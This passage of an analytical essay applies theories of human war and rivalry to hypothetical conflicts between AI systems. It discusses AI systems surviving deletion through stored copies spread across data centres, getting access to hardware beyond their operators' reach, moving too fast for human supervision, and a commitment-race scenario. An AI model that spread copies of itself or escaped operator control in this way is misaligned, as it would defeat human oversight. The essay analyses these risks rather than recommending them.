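| Survival through copies | Organizations re-form from what an attacker missed | Carries over | Observed in simple programs, argued for large models |
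| Divisible goods | Make a settlement easier | Carries over | Argument |
| Speed of shifts in power | Usually slow enough for both sides to adjust | Probably reverses | Argument |
| Inspecting and binding each other | Difficult, so many deals fail | Unknown | Argument |
| Memory and identity | People die and aims change | Unknown | Argument, though developers do replace models often |
| Internal costs | Casualties and elections push leaders to stop | Reverses | Observed in present systems, argued for later ones |
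| Outside powers | Patrons rescue or restrain their clients | Carries over | Observed while people control the hardware |
| Cheapness of each attack | Small attacks continue when large ones are too costly | Carries over, probably more strongly | Partly observed in cyber operations |

### Copies and the machines they need

The Taliban needed commanders, recruits, money and a refuge to rebuild after 2001, whereas a program needs only a stored copy and a machine to run it on. If there were 1,000 copies and an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of finding and deleting each one, the chance of deleting them all would be about 1 in 23,000.

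Copies of a large model are rarely so independent. Mirai was small enough to run on a camera, but the most capable AI systems need racks of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. If all thousand copies ran in three data centres, and an attacker had a 90 percent chance of disabling each centre, the attacker would stop every copy 73 percent of the time. A few stored copies might survive elsewhere, but they could not run until someone found them new machines. Losing hardware may therefore threaten a large AI system in the way that losing recruits threatens an insurgency.

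Shared hardware could also make rivals more careful. Two systems that rent machines from the same company, or draw power from the same grid, cannot destroy that company or grid without shutting themselves down. They resemble enemies who can each destroy the other's city, except that the attack itself, rather than retaliation, would harm the attacker. This restraint would disappear if each system had its own chips and power stations.

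### What they would be fighting over

Computing power, electricity and money can be divided into almost any shares, so two AI systems that wanted more of them could usually find a bargain. They might even be able to settle who gets something indivisible by drawing lots, an idea from Powell. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, builds on this idea by imagining two countries that trust the same war simulator and let one run of it decide who gets a territory.

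For example, suppose a territory is worth 100, one country has a 60 percent chance of winning it, and war would do 15 worth of damage to each country. Fighting is then worth 45 to the stronger country and 25 to the weaker. The simulated war avoids the damage, so it is worth 60 and 40. AI systems might be better than governments at building a simulator that both sides trust. But, as with drawing lots, the loser may refuse to accept the result. Clifton therefore regards unreliable promises and private information as more likely causes of war than indivisible goods.

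Some aims leave much less to share. Two systems that each want sole control of how all later systems are trained are like two governments that both claim to rule Korea. A system might also value its rival's losses for their own sake. If it valued them more than it minded its own losses, the prospect of destruction, which normally makes a bargain more attractive, would make it less attractive. Developers do not try to train such preferences, but nobody can be sure that training will never produce them.

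Two systems that both want to settle may still insist on different divisions. Each might think it deserves 60 percent, for example because one judges fairness by need and the other by strength. If neither will accept less, they fight over the difference, as people do.

### How fast power shifts

Azerbaijan took more than a decade to turn its oil income into a military advantage over the Armenians. Rendall and colleagues warn that rapidly improving AI could shift the balance between states much faster, and that fear of such a shift could make states quick to strike in a crisis. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge how far behind it is. The same worries apply to rivals that are themselves AI systems, since installing new software could change their strength.

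But AI systems might also negotiate faster, and what matters in Powell's model is how much power shifts before the two sides can next adjust their terms. If both are patient and war destroys a share c of everything they could divide, his condition for war becomes

Δp(1 − c) > c,

where Δp is the rise in one side's chance of winning before the next adjustment. If war destroys a fifth, the declining side attacks only when it faces a shift of more than 25 percentage points. A shift of 40 points in one step would lead to war. If it happened evenly over a week, and the two sides adjusted their terms every hour, each step would be only about a quarter of a point and they could avoid fighting.

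This escape requires steady growth and something of value to hand over at each step. A new model that goes into service in one afternoon shifts power in a single large step, and negotiating beforehand doesn't make that step smaller. Building data centres and power stations takes years, so rivals limited by hardware might face slower shifts. Even so, power would probably shift faster between AI systems than it has in most human rivalries.

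### Seeing inside each other and keeping promises

Human rivals cannot read each other's minds or bind their successors, but programs can, in principle, read each other's code. Clifton points to work on "program equilibrium", in which each player submits a program that can examine its opponent's. Suppose each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Each player can submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both do, each loses 1. A player that switches to a program that betrays no longer matches its opponent, so the opponent betrays it too and it loses 2.

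Here the promise is part of the program, so the commitment problem disappears. This would be harder to achieve with large AI systems. A system would have to prove that it was running the code it displayed, and even the developers of today's large models cannot reliably tell what a model will do by examining its billions of weights. Inspection might also show a rival where to attack, much as Japan could not justify its confidence in 1904 without revealing its plans.

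A better ability to commit could make conflict more dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Clifton's version, a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 for a crash. If neither can commit, one equilibrium is for each to go straight a tenth of the time, so they crash in one meeting out of a hundred. If drivers can commit by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, the first to do so wins. Both therefore have reason to hurry, and if they do it at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

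Clifton calls a contest of this kind between AI systems a commitment race. Transparency could reduce the danger if each side noticed the other preparing to commit. It could also encourage the race, because a commitment has little effect on a rival who cannot see it. States have already tried similar commitments. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and suggest that such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

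Systems based on the same model might cooperate without promising each other anything. Each could reason that its opponent, being nearly identical, will probably make the same choice it does, so cooperating is the better choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. The long, restrained game that GPT-5.2 played against itself in Payne's tournament is consistent with such reasoning, but it was a single game and could have other explanations.

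### Memory and successors

Human hatreds last because parents and schools pass them on, but they can fade because each generation learns a slightly different version. An AI system could keep an exact record of every clash. Such a record might prevent some mistaken retaliation, since both sides could check how an incident began, but it could also preserve a suspicion that people would eventually have forgotten.

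The more serious possibility is that aims would stop changing. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an institution run by AGI might enforce a constitution indefinitely. The institution would store copies of the original system's weights in several places, so no single attack could destroy them all. As later versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

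A system that regularly compared itself with an old copy could preserve a hostile aim as easily as a constitution. Egypt and Israel made peace partly because their leaders' aims changed, and a rival that used this method might never change its aims. But the method depends on someone continuing to run the old copy and obey it. The old copy might also misjudge a world that had changed since its training. Nobody has shown that this proposed design would hold for decades.

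Present systems are much less stable than this. Developers usually replace a model within a year or two, and the new model does not automatically inherit the old one's memories or aims. If the new model drops the quarrel, the old one has in effect been eliminated without any action by its enemy. If the new model receives the old one's records and instructions, the rivalry may continue under a new name, much as FARC continued under new commanders. Which of these outcomes would be normal depends on choices developers have not yet made.

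### Costs at home

Bennett linked the end of rivalries to domestic politics. War kills people whose families can vote, protest or stop obeying. AI systems have no casualties of this kind, no elections and no generals who could take over. If human rivalries usually end because of these pressures, rivalries between AI systems could last longer.

Some causes of war would also disappear. No faction inside an AI system would need a victory to stay in power, unless the system consisted of many copies whose aims had drifted apart. No leader would have to look tough to an angry public.

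Fighting would still use up resources. A system that spends 30 percent of its computing time on attack and defence has 70 percent left for its other goals. A settlement that cut the figure to 10 percent would leave it 90 percent, or nearly 29 percent more. Human rivals have the same reason to limit their arms, but it rests on calculation alone, and they have often ignored it until events at home forced them to change policy.

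As long as people own the systems, human politics also affects the rivalry through the owners. A company whose model was damaging a competitor's model would face lawsuits and pressure from customers and regulators. Those pressures would affect the model only if the company responded to them.

### Patrons and operators

The people who run AI systems have more power over them than most patrons have over their clients. Washington could press Greece and Turkey to withdraw from two islets, but it could not shut down either government. An operator can usually stop its own system, limit what it may do or train a replacement. Cloud companies and governments could do the same to several systems at once. On Wikipedia, this power ended the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot, but only after somebody noticed it.

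Operators can also prolong a conflict. A state that benefits from what its AI does to an enemy has little reason to stop the AI, just as Iran had little reason to disarm Hezbollah. If two rival systems are each backed by a government determined to restore them after every defeat, neither can eliminate the other, however one-sided their clashes become.

Kempkey and colleagues examine how outside powers kept smaller wars from drawing them into direct conflict. They note that no Cold War proxy conflict turned into a war between the great powers. They attribute this to communication between the superpowers, having hours to make decisions, respect for each other's nuclear limits, and patrons' somewhat loose control over the forces they backed, which let patrons avoid blame for what those forces did. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to weaken several of these safeguards, particularly by shortening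 the time for decisions.

The same problem would affect operators who tried to restrain rival AI systems. A person who needs ten minutes to understand an exchange cannot supervise one that is over in ten seconds, except by setting limits beforehand. Outside control would also weaken if a system got access to machines that its operator could not reach. For now, most capable systems run on hardware that a known company controls, so this condition is more likely than the others to hold between rival AI systems.

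### Cheap attacks

Small attacks continue in many rivalries because they require little from the attacker and seldom lead to all-out war. Software attacks can require even less. Once someone has written one, a program can try it against thousands of targets for little more than the price of the electricity, so it may be worth trying even if it almost always fails. Similarly, in the earlier bargaining example, even a temporary victory was worth fighting for when war destroyed little.

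Attacks that take little effort are dangerous mainly because there can be so many of them. If each attack has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a much larger conflict, twenty border raids a year create a yearly risk of 0.2 percent. Twenty thousand automated attacks a year would raise it to about 86 percent. A limit on escalation that could last for generations between human rivals might therefore fail within a year or two between AI systems, even if each attack were as unlikely to escalate as a raid.

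Attacks may be rarer than this, because using a software flaw can reveal it, and the victim may then repair it on all its machines at once. States have also used cyber operations against rivals less destructively than many officials expected. But the victim of a hidden attack may not know there is anything to repair or retaliate against. Rendall and colleagues describe a crisis in which one side confronts the other without knowing that its own systems are already compromised. Hezbollah similarly did not know that its pagers contained explosives until they blew up.
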